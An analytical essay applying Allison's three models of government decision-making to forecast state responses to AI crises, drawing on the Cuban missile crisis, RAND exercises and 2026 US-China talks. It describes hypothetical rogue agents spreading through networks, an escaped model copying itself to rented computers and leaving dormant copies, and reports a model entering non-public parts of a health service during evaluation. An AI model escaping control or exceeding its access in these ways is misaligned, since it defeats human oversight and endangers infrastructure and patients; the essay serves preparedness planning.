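# Using Allison's three models to anticipate government behavior in an AI crisis

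## The three models and the crisis they came from

Graham Allison's three models explain why a government acted as it did. Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, developed them in the late 1960s by explaining the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 first as the choice of a rational state, then as the output of large organizations following their routines, and finally as the result of bargaining among officials. *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book on the models, became a standard text in courses on foreign policy and public administration. Allison revised it with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999. Analysts mostly use the models to explain past decisions, but they can also use them to forecast what a government is likely to do next. Such a forecast would be useful in an AI crisis because officials would have little time and no close precedent.

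The term "AI crisis" covers two kinds of event. One is an acute emergency caused by an AI system or its misuse. For example, an AI agent might spread through hospital networks in several countries, with neither its developer nor the people running it able to stop it. The other is a gain in capability so fast that governments must decide how to respond within days or weeks. For instance, a company might tell its government that an unreleased model can break into most military networks and that a foreign rival may be a month behind.

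### Thirteen days in October 1962

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in western Cuba. President John F. Kennedy learned of the photographs on October 16 and gathered about fifteen advisers, known as ExComm, who spent most of a week debating in secret. They considered doing nothing, applying diplomatic pressure, approaching Fidel Castro privately, invading the island, bombing the missile sites, and imposing a naval blockade. Most of the group, including Kennedy, at first preferred bombing. On October 22, Kennedy instead announced the blockade, under the milder name of "quarantine", and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles.

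Soviet cargo ships stopped short of the blockade on October 24. Four days later Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately assured the Soviets that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. He later put the odds of disaster at "between 1 out of 3 and even".

### What each model explains

Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that analysts explain foreign policy through assumptions they seldom notice, and that different assumptions lead them to look for different evidence. The most common set is Model I, the rational actor. An analyst using it explains an action as the choice of a single government pursuing its goals based on its beliefs. The analyst thinks in terms of goals, options, consequences and choice, and infers from a state's action that it must have had some goal the action served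 best. The model also supports predictions about likelihood. If an option's drawbacks grow or its chance of success falls, the government becomes less likely to choose it.

Model II, organizational behavior, starts from the fact that agencies, rather than presidents, fly the planes and board the ships. Agencies act through standard operating procedures, which are routines they have rehearsed and can carry out without inventing anything new. Allison compared this to football, where the quarterback can call only plays the team has already practiced. The analyst therefore explains an organization's output by asking which routines existed the day before, and predicts that what an agency does tomorrow will differ only slightly from what it does today.

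Model III, governmental politics, explains an action as the result of bargaining among officials with different stakes and powers, a result that none of them may have wanted. The action channel, the regular path for making a given kind of decision, determines who takes part and with what power. To forecast an action, the analyst first infers each official's position from that official's job, following a saying that Allison credited to the political scientist Don Price, "where you stand depends on where you sit". The analyst then asks which coalition will form.

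*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), the conference version of the article, sets out the different questions that the three models lead an analyst to ask about the Soviet missiles. With the first model, the analyst asks why the Soviet Union decided to place missiles in Cuba; with the second, which organizations produced which parts of the deployment; and with the third, who bargained with whom, and over what, to produce the decisions behind it.

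### The blockade, explained three times

A Model I analyst explains Kennedy's choice of a blockade by finding a flaw in each alternative. Doing nothing would have made Kennedy's solemn warning meaningless. Diplomacy would have been too slow to stop the crews from readying the missiles. An invasion would have set American troops against some 20,000 Soviet soldiers and invited a Soviet move on Berlin. An air strike would have needed at least 500 sorties to be sure of success, and it would have killed Russians without warning. The blockade was a middle course between inaction and attack. It left the next move to Khrushchev and meant that any clash would take place in the Caribbean, where the United States was strongest. On this account, Allison writes, the blockade was "the United States' only real option".

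Model II focuses on two things that this account takes as given: when the missiles were discovered and which options were available. An American agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile on September 12, but such reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. On October 4 officials decided to send a plane over western Cuba. The Air Force and the CIA then argued over whose pilots should fly it, and the successful flight took place ten days after the decision. Kennedy thought that another week's delay would have led to a less prudent choice.

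Organizational routines also shaped the options Kennedy was given. He and his advisers wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners began from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and because American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", they concluded that only extensive bombing would work. Their commander would promise no more than 90 percent effectiveness for a smaller strike. In fact the missiles took six days to move and reassemble. No one established this until the second week, when the Navy was already enforcing a blockade according to its own procedures.

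The third explanation begins with Kennedy's political position. Republicans had made Cuba the main issue of the coming congressional elections, and in September Kennedy had publicly promised to act if offensive weapons appeared there. Doing nothing was hardly an option for him, whatever its strategic merits. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara at first argued that the missiles changed little, then saw that Kennedy wanted a strong response and settled for the blockade. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, opposed a surprise attack as another Pearl Harbor. Once the presidential counsel Theodore Sorensen joined them, the blockade had the support of the advisers Kennedy trusted most, while the air strike was supported by people with whom he was less at ease. The Air Force's mistaken estimate gave the blockade's supporters their best argument. Allison concluded that several factors had coincided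 by luck, and that if any one had been missing, the air strike might have gone ahead.

An analyst using only Model I would have called the blockade nearly certain, but with all three models the same analyst would have seen that the decision was close and depended partly on an error in a manual.

### Bendor and Hammond's objections

*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond 1992), the most searching critique, examines the models' logic rather than the history. It classifies possible models by four assumptions: whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether the many share goals, whether decision-makers are fully rational, and whether they have complete information. Model I fits clearly into this scheme, but Models II and III do not, and both can fall into the same category, with many decision-makers of limited rationality and conflicting goals. If they do, it is hard to know which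 of the two a piece of evidence supports.

They object that Allison made Model I too weak to be a fair rival. His rational government tends to have one goal, makes only one choice and faces no uncertainty. Above all, it picks the best option as though nobody else were choosing. States in a crisis respond to each other, so the proper tool is game theory, which predicts a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

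Bendor and Hammond illustrate the point with a small game. The United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles or refrain. Close inspection is worth 1 to the United States if there are missiles and −1 if there are none; casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none. If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviets prefer to refrain. If the Soviets refrain, the Americans prefer to inspect casually, but then the Soviets prefer to install, which makes the Americans prefer close inspection again. No pair of definite choices is stable, so in the only equilibrium each side chooses at random with fixed odds. If q is the chance that the Soviets install, the Americans are indifferent between close and casual inspection when 2q − 1 = 2 − 3q, which gives q = 3/5. Even a perfect Model I forecaster of this game could therefore give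 only the odds of each choice.

The charge against Model II is that Allison wrongly inferred simple, predictable behavior from simple routines. A simple rule can produce varied behavior if its inputs vary. A fire brigade's drill is fixed, but where the brigade goes depends on the fire. A few rules can combine in a vast number of ways, as the moves of the six kinds of chess piece do. Large bodies of rules, such as a tax code, contain conflicting provisions, and an outsider cannot tell which one an official will apply. A rule applied repeatedly to its own last result can even produce values that look random. For example, starting from 0.4, the rule x(t+1) = 3.7 × x(t) × (1 − x(t)) gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and the series never settles.

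Bendor and Hammond add that organizations often outperform their members. If n teams work independently on a problem and each has a chance p of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With four teams and even odds for each, at least one succeeds 94 percent of the time. Allison drew on the work of the organization theorist Herbert Simon, who similarly valued routines because they let people with limited abilities do difficult work. But Allison's account of 1962 presents routines almost entirely as obstacles.

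Bendor and Hammond say that their argument here is theoretical, and it doesn't prove that real agencies behave chaotically. It does limit forecasting, because a list of an agency's routines is still good evidence of what the agency can do but weaker evidence of which routine it will use.

Model III fares worst. A president can appoint and dismiss senior officials, so it is unclear why he would need to bargain with them. Officials who disagree may share a goal and differ only on how to reach it, in which case evidence and argument might settle the matter. The record also does not show Kennedy accepting a compromise he disliked, since he and his closest associates came to favor the blockade. Although the model describes politics inside a hierarchy, it explains little about how rank affects the outcome. Bendor and Hammond call it "an analytical kitchen sink" because it includes so many influences,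 down to personality and old debts, which means that almost any outcome would fit it.

### What the 1999 edition changed

Allison and Zelikow (1999) rewrote most of *Essence of Decision* but kept its structure. They had evidence that nobody outside government had in 1971, including Kennedy's secret recordings of the deliberations and material from Soviet files, and they acknowledged that it showed some of the original explanations were wrong. Model I now draws on game theory and psychology. Model II, formerly "organizational process", puts more emphasis on how organizations expand what a government can do before they constrain it, which partly answers the point about Simon. Model III now includes more on how well individual officials perform and how groups work.

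The revised version kept the account of the blockade as a joint product. In Hood's (2020) summary in *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, the blockade and the accompanying threat of attack formed a collage of what Kennedy, McNamara, the CIA director John McCone and the UN ambassador Adlai Stevenson each wanted.

The historian Barton Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the old edition's conceptual problems. This seems right at least about Model III, because the revised chapter adds groupthink, agenda-setting and the difficulty of controlling one's agents to a model that critics already thought overloaded. Model I also keeps an old weakness, acknowledged in the book itself, which is that an imaginative analyst can find a rational purpose behind any action.

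### From explanation to forecast

That concession matters most in forecasting. Someone explaining the blockade knows that it happened and can pick out the goals, routines and alliances that led to it. If Kennedy had bombed the sites, the same analyst could have explained just as fluently why a rational president had to. A forecaster has the same mass of facts but no outcome to sort them by, and the facts most important to Model III, about who trusts whom, are usually secret until participants publish their memoirs. Allison described the three accounts as ways of generating hypotheses rather than testing them.

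Allison also used the models to make forecasts. In August 1968 he asked when North Vietnam would surrender. Under Model I, it would surrender when the costs of fighting exceeded the benefits. Under Model II, it would surrender later than that, because armies report their own failures badly, and its first approaches would be clumsy. Under Model III, surrender would follow a change in who held power in Hanoi. All three answers were sensible, but they were wrong because the question assumed that North Vietnam would surrender. Instead, American troops left in 1973, and the North conquered the South in 1975.

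The predictions were better in a second case. In 1969, many analysts expected, on Model I grounds, that the Soviet Union would agree not to deploy ballistic missile defenses. Allison thought this much less likely under Model II, because a ban would badly weaken the Soviet organization that ran the program. Under Model III, a deal seemed easier to reach if it spared the organizations that powerful officials controlled. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that limited such defenses without banning them and let the Soviet Union keep its system around Moscow. The Model I prediction was right about the direction, and Models II and III help explain the terms.

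This suggests an order of work for an AI crisis:

1. Ask what a unified government would choose, given its aims, its beliefs and the likely replies of other states. This needs the least inside information and produces a short list of options with rough odds.
2. Ask what its agencies can carry out. Strike off or postpone whatever nobody has rehearsed, and add whatever agencies will do without waiting for an order.
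3. Ask who will bargain over the options that remain, through which action channel, and whose support the leader needs.

Suppose the agent in the hospital networks is running on rented computers. A unified government would want those computers switched off at once. If no agency has ever ordered a cloud company to do that, the government's first response will probably be the kind of warnings and technical advice that agencies issue every week. Health officials may then press for a shutdown while intelligence officials want to watch the agent a little longer to establish who or what caused the incident.

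Averaging the three differing forecasts would be a mistake here, because they partly cover different periods. A surgical air strike was not among Kennedy's options in the first week but was available by the end of the second. Similarly, an analyst might forecast advice in the first two days and a shutdown order in the following week. When forecasts for the same moment conflict, the leader's attention is a useful guide. Bendor and Hammond cite a study in which the political scientist Wilfrid Kohl found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention or had no clear preference. In an acute emergency, then, the leader's known views should count for more than a tally of advisers, though the leader still chooses from what the agencies put forward. If the conflict remains, the analyst should keep both forecasts, give each a probability, and write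 down in advance what would favor one over the other, such as a lawyer starting to draft the shutdown order.

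## First step: ask what each government would choose and what it might misread

To make a Model I forecast, an analyst lists what each government wants, what it could do, and what it believes about the situation. The analyst then picks the option that would best serve the government's goals if its beliefs were true. This forecast is fragile because the government's beliefs will change much faster than its goals or options in the first days of an AI crisis. Altering the beliefs one at a time helps show which change would make the government choose differently.

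If the agent is spreading through hospital networks in several countries, Washington wants to stop the damage, avoid a war and keep its technical lead over China. It could deal with the agent alone, ask Beijing for help, or treat the attack as Beijing's work and retaliate. A rise from 50 infected hospitals to 500 makes all three options more urgent but hardly changes how Washington ranks them, while the ranking reverses if the suspect changes from a careless company to the Chinese military. The forecast therefore depends on whom Washington blames, and the analyst should concentrate on what evidence officials will have and when. In a rapid capability gain, the forecast is more likely to depend on how far behind officials believe the rival is.

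The beliefs on the list must be the government's own, including the mistaken ones. In 1962 both governments made serious mistakes.

### What Washington and Moscow got wrong in 1962

On September 19, 1962, less than a month before the U-2 photographed the missile sites, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of the Soviet buildup in Cuba. The analysts saw that Moscow would gain militarily by putting ballistic missiles there, but they thought Moscow was unlikely to do it. As far as they knew, it had never stationed such missiles outside Soviet territory, and doing so in Cuba would carry a much greater risk of conflict with the United States than it had taken before.

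Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later defended it by arguing that the deployment was a blunder and that Khrushchev had misjudged how Kennedy would react. That is true, but it also shows where the analysts went wrong. They had worked out what a well-informed Soviet leader would do, while Khrushchev thought he could hide the missiles until after the American elections in November and that Kennedy would then accept them. Given those beliefs, the deployment was a reasonable gamble. McCone, the CIA director, came closer by starting from what the Soviets had already built. He asked what their new anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba were meant to protect, and concluded that it was probably ballistic missiles.

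The Americans also undercounted the Soviet troops. They estimated around 10,000 during the crisis and raised the figure to about 22,000 afterwards. Decades later, they learned that there had been about 42,000. These troops had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion force, which American officials learned only in 1992. The invasion that Kennedy's advisers considered was therefore far more dangerous than it looked to them. An analyst forecasting their choice would have needed their estimate of 10,000, even though forecasting the outcome of an invasion would have required the true figure.

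### An attack that nobody could attribute

The belief most likely to decide a government's response to an AI emergency is its attribution, meaning who or what it thinks caused the incident. RAND, an American research organization, tested this in a series of tabletop exercises, discussions in which participants play officials responding to an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the US National Security Council held without the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

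The scenario has two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, a week later, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they have not communicated with anyone.

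In every run, the participants spent the first turn discussing who was to blame for the attack, and the responses they favored depended on the answer. If China had done it, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They judged these responses mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking it for close cooperation.

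Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots. These measures are the safest predictions for the first days, although participants doubted that the government could shut down the right systems.

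The exercises are better evidence about the structure of the problem than about what a real cabinet would do. RAND counted 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience. Nobody played the Chinese government, so participants never had to respond to Beijing. Still, all four groups found that their choice depended on attribution, even though the groups had quite different members.

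### How one message can reverse a choice

A small calculation shows how sensitive such a choice can be. The losses in this table are invented, and the example assumes only a rogue AI or China could be responsible.

| Washington's response | Cost if a rogue AI did it | Cost if China did it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint action with Beijing | 10 | 60 |
| Mobilizing against Beijing | 100 | 20 |

Let p be the probability Washington assigns to a rogue AI being the cause. The expected loss from joint action is 10p + 60(1 − p), or 60 − 50p. The expected loss from mobilizing is 100p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 80p. The two are equal when p = 40/130, or about 0.31. Above that level Washington should cooperate, even if it thinks China is probably guilty, because in this example wrongly mobilizing is a worse mistake than wrongly cooperating.

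Suppose Washington starts at p = 0.25. Joint action then has an expected loss of 47.5 and mobilizing has one of 40, so Washington mobilizes. A message from Beijing raises p to 0.45. The expected loss is now 37.5 for joint action and 56 for mobilizing, so Washington cooperates, even though its goals and options haven't changed.

How much a message changes p depends on what it contains. Beijing would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. If it would do so 95 percent of the time when innocent and 90 percent of the time when guilty, a denial raises p only from 0.25 to 0.26. Sending a sample of the agent's code and records of attacks on its own power companies would raise p more. If Beijing would send such evidence 75 percent of the time when innocent and send forgeries 30 percent of the time when guilty, p rises to about 0.45. On the same assumptions, silence lowers p to about 0.11,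 so a government that fails to answer for some unrelated reason can look guilty.

The calculation also shows why RAND's participants wanted faster attribution. If Washington could learn the cause for certain before acting, its expected loss at p = 0.25 would fall from 40 to 17.5, so it should accept up to 22.5 units of extra damage while it investigates. Waiting may do more damage than that if officials expect another attack within hours. Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about further attacks pushed participants toward more aggressive responses.

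Real officials will not agree on numbers like these, and the threshold depends on them. If officials feared that Beijing would pretend to cooperate and use the time to seize Taiwan, they might put the loss from wrongly cooperating at 110 instead of 60. The threshold would then be 0.5, and the message that raised p to 0.45 would not change their decision. An analyst should try several sets of losses and see how often the forecast changes.

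Bendor and Hammond's point that states respond to each other applies here, because Beijing would be making a similar calculation. An innocent Chinese government would have to decide whether to share evidence that might expose weaknesses in its own networks. It would be more willing to share it if it thought Washington was still undecided. If it saw American forces mobilizing, it might put its own forces on alert instead, which Washington could take as a sign of guilt. The timing of the first message could therefore matter as much as its content.

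### What hotlines can and cannot do

In 1962 messages moved slowly. Khrushchev's long letter of October 26, which suggested a way out of the crisis, took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Before Kennedy replied, Moscow radio broadcast a tougher letter that demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled sending his reports home by commercial telegram, which a messenger collected by bicycle. Khrushchev announced his acceptance over the radio on October 28 partly to save time.

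The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line between their capitals. It linked teletype machines because written messages gave leaders time to think and made translation mistakes less likely. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, he told Moscow that the American aircraft flying toward the area were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

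In 1971 the two sides signed two more agreements. One added satellite links to the hotline. The other listed events that required a warning, including any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. In it, each side also promised to do all it could to make its own weapon harmless in such a case. An agreement on AI could include a similar list and promise, so that officials would know in advance which events to report and what to do about their own systems.

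The case for an AI hotline is that one government might mistake an accident for an attack. Participants in all four RAND exercises wanted a back channel to China that both sides had set up and become familiar with before a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. In one exercise, participants pointed out that a rogue agent might have compromised most of the world's telecommunications. An AI hotline would then need equipment that the agent could not reach, which the designers of the 1963 line did not have to consider.

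A common objection is that China may not answer. On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said it immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, and that China refused. The Chinese defense ministry replied that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Beijing had also canceled several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It has tended to treat such contacts as a sign of good relations and to withdraw them when relations are bad.

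The objection is serious, but the balloon incident is an imperfect guide to an AI emergency. By the time Austin asked for the call, the balloon was in the sea and Beijing had little to gain from talking. If a rogue agent were damaging both Chinese and American power stations, Beijing would have a strong reason to answer. A Model I analyst should expect it to answer when both countries are being harmed and Washington has accused nobody, but should be much less confident once Washington has made a public accusation.

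### The incident channel agreed in 2026

The United States and China agreed to create a channel of this kind during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The American terms are in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese terms are in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans wrote "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese wrote "AI" and "in November 2026". According to Xinhua, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate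 memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The difference in vocabulary is probably harmless. A bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. The published terms contain no such threshold. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

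These gaps remained in mid-November. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned channel as a direct way to alert the other side to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

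A real case shows how hard the threshold is to set. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI admitted one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, American officials would have had no published rule for deciding whether to call Beijing. They might also have hesitated because a warning would have meant admitting that an American model was involved.

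Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed on a narrower point, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua mentioned neither that agreement nor the incident channel. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued.

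The November meeting produced statements of principle but no published procedure for using the channel. An analyst making a forecast in December 2026 should treat the channel as a promise and not assume that it works. If an AI crisis began now, the first messages would probably go through embassies and officials who already know each other, such as Bessent and the Chinese officials he discussed the channel with. Such messages can still be fast, but the recipients would have no agreed format for technical evidence and little practice in judging it.

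### Missiles were easier to see than AI

Even a good hotline carries only what the other side chooses to send. In 1962 Kennedy could check much of what the Soviets told him. American aircraft photographed the missile sites as Soviet crews took them apart. Castro refused to admit inspectors, so the Soviets uncovered the missiles on the decks of their departing ships and the Americans counted 42 of them. A year earlier, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that American fears of a "missile gap" were unfounded. The photographs of Cuba never revealed how many nuclear warheads were there, but they settled the questions on which Kennedy's choice depended.

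Photographs reveal less about AI. A satellite can show a new data center and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a more capable model or serving ordinary customers. Two companies with similar buildings may have models of very different ability. A government that fears its rival is only a month behind may have to rely on spies, published test results and the rival's own claims, and it could overestimate or underestimate the rival's progress.

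A halt in development would be even harder to confirm. A missile that leaves on a ship is gone, but a company that deletes a model can keep a copy on a few disks, and researchers can keep working in an unmonitored building. Inspectors inside the data centers could learn more, but neither government is likely to let its rival into some of its most valuable companies during an emergency lasting days. A Model I analyst should therefore expect the two governments to cooperate more readily against a runaway agent than on a mutual halt, since each can see on its own networks whether the attacks have stopped.

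## Second step: list what each agency can already do

To make a Model II forecast, an analyst asks which of the options a government would want could be started immediately by an agency. Agencies need months to design, staff and rehearse a new routine, so in the first days of an AI crisis they will mostly use existing ones, even when these suit the problem badly. They will also continue what they had already scheduled, because nobody can stop a routine they don't know about.

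### Why the Soviet missile sites were easy to see

Khrushchev's plan depended on hiding the missiles until November, yet the sites in the U-2 photographs were almost in the open. This puzzles a Model I analyst, because a rational planner would have concealed them. Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* that Soviet crews had never camouflaged missile sites at home and built the Cuban ones the same way.

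Soviet records now allow a check. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* introduces more than 30 military papers that the Russian Defense Ministry declassified in May 2022. One of them, *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (Statsenko, 1962), by the general who commanded the missile division in Cuba, describes men who worked hard at concealment. They unloaded the missiles only at night, drove them inland in Cuban uniforms, and gave orders in memorized Spanish. But their standard camouflage nets suited the vegetation of cooler countries and showed up against tropical leaves at the launch sites. Planners had also counted on palm groves for cover, but Statsenko's men found about 50 palms per hectare, whose crowns were no more than four meters wide and covered a sixteenth of the ground.

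Allison was therefore wrong that the crews did not try to hide the sites, but right that they relied on habits and equipment from home. Cuban power stations supplied current at a frequency that Soviet equipment could not use, and nobody had checked beforehand. Survey teams proposed better-hidden sites, but their superiors rejected them, at first because they did not match the General Staff's directive.

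Decisions at the top also mattered. The General Staff shortened the deadline in September, and the crews prioritized readying the missiles over hiding them. General Yesin, a participant whose account appears in the Belfer Center's *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, says secrecy limited the planning to a small circle of officers, none of them missile specialists. According to HistoryNet, Khrushchev's colleague Anastas Mikoyan had warned him that Cuba's thin palm cover would not hide the launchers. The nets were the wrong color because of routine, but haste and secrecy help explain why nobody replaced them.

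The same division had all 24 of its launchers ready by October 27, several days ahead of schedule. An agency short of time will probably finish the tasks it has drilled and neglect the rest.

### Forces that leaders did not control

The American Navy had its own procedures for a blockade. By the usual account, when McNamara asked Admiral George Anderson how his ships would stop the first Soviet vessel, Anderson pointed to the Manual of Naval Regulations. McNamara wanted to use the blockade to send Khrushchev a message, and he forbade live ammunition against Soviet vessels.

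Submarines were harder to deal with because the Americans could not reach them by radio underwater. According to *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025), the Americans improvised a signal to surface by dropping practice depth charges. They sent Moscow an explanation, but it probably never reached the submarine captains. On October 27 the charges damaged the Soviet submarine B-59, whose batteries were nearly flat and whose crew were fainting from the heat. The captain thought he was under attack, which is the danger of a new signal that only one side has learned. When the submarine surfaced, it met what his men remembered as machine-gun fire, and he ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. Another senior officer, who happened to be aboard, talked him out of using it.

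Soviet troops shot down a U-2 over Cuba. Their commander had reserved the decision to fire for himself, but he was ill and his deputies could not reach him. They had been trained to expect bombers after a reconnaissance plane. Statsenko adds that the air defenses had been ready since October 1, but that their superiors did not let them turn on their radars until October 26, the day before the shootdown. An analyst should therefore record both who has a capability and who can authorize its use, because an agency can start using it almost as soon as permission changes.

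The other U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace during a scheduled flight to collect air samples near the North Pole. The American fighters that went to protect it carried nuclear missiles. Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* describes such deployments as standard operating procedure on both sides. Glaeser argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev each assumed the other controlled his forces, and so mistook local actions for deliberate moves.

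Intelligence agencies could cause a similar misunderstanding in an AI crisis. If they regularly probe a rival's networks, those probes may continue after an unexplained cyberattack and look like preparation for another. A forecaster should ask which operations are already scheduled and whether the leader knows about them.

### An inventory for an escaped model

Suppose that an unreleased American model has copied itself to rented computers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example to argue that planners need not predict when this will happen. They can ask who would detect it today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal power the government would use to stop the model.

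The table gives provisional American answers for December 2026. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.

| Question | Likely answer | How well practiced |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects it? | The developer, from its security logs, or the cloud company, from suspicious accounts | Routine for intruders, much less so for a model acting alone |
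| Which agency is responsible? | CISA for affected networks and the FBI for a suspected crime; unclear for the model itself | Routine for ordinary cyberattacks |
| What legal power stops it? | A court warrant, unless the cloud company acts voluntarily | Some experience with malicious software |
| Which companies must cooperate? | The developer to identify copies, and every cloud company hosting one | Depends on existing contacts |
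| Who confirms that every copy is gone? | Probably the developer | Little or no practice |

The last question is easy to overlook. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containing a system from eliminating the threat, because a contained system may have left dormant copies that restart once officials lift the restrictions. Someone has to decide when it is safe to turn the computers back on.

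An agency listed in the table may still be unable to do the work. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. In June the agency still had no Senate-confirmed leader, and the White House was proposing to cut its budget by another $700 million. CISA can still issue warnings, but it has fewer experienced people to run an unfamiliar operation alongside its daily work.

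The FBI has obtained warrants to delete malicious software from privately owned computers, so agents and judges have already done something similar to deleting copies of an AI system. A warrant would be less useful if copies were running abroad, where the US government would need help from other governments.

Officials may also use a power that Congress created for another purpose. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary process for testing advanced models. Before it could begin, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. According to the Brennan Center, the department used its authority over exports of sensitive technology, apparently after another company reported a loophole in the models' safeguards. To anticipate this, an analyst would have needed to look beyond the new process to the powers that some office already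 knew how to use.

In the case of the escaped model, the developer and the cloud company would probably close the accounts they can find on the first day, while CISA drafts a warning. The FBI would seek warrants over the next few days. A coordinated shutdown across several companies and countries would come later, if at all.

### What happens when a response needs everything

Mengesha and colleagues developed a method for making such inventories across many emergencies. Their method covers four classes of emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, which gives eight combinations. For loss of control, one feature is whether AI has been improving itself. They vary the features to avoid planning repeatedly for the same kind of disaster, as the US government did when 12 of its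 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

Each government capability consists of an action and its target, such as containing a model or its computing infrastructure. For each scenario, raters ask whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score the capability's effectiveness and side effects from one to three.

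In a small pilot, the team itself rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. In the worst loss-of-control scenarios, a response would need 12 of the 13 and have no substitute for any of those 12. Cyberattacks and biological attacks looked more manageable because existing agencies could improvise more of the response.

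If 12 capabilities are independent and each is 90 percent likely to be ready, the chance that all are ready is 0.9¹², or 28 percent. If each is 95 percent likely to be ready, the chance rises to 54 percent. For a 90 percent chance that all are ready, a government would need each to be about 99.1 percent likely to be ready.

Bendor and Hammond's point about independent teams suggests backing up each capability with a second team. If each team is ready 90 percent of the time, at least one of the two will be ready 99 percent of the time, and the chance of a complete response across all 12 capabilities rises to 0.99¹², or 89 percent. The two teams have to be separate, however, because teams that depend on the same cloud company could fail together.

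In practice, the capabilities are unlikely to be independent of one another. A well-run government may have most of them and a badly run one few, which would make the chance of having all 12 higher than 28 percent. A response with one part missing can also still help, since closing half the accounts might slow an escaped model down. The pilot's ratings assume a generally competent government, so they do not reflect staff cuts at a particular agency. The figure of 12 is best taken as a warning against forecasting a complete response just because most of its parts exist.

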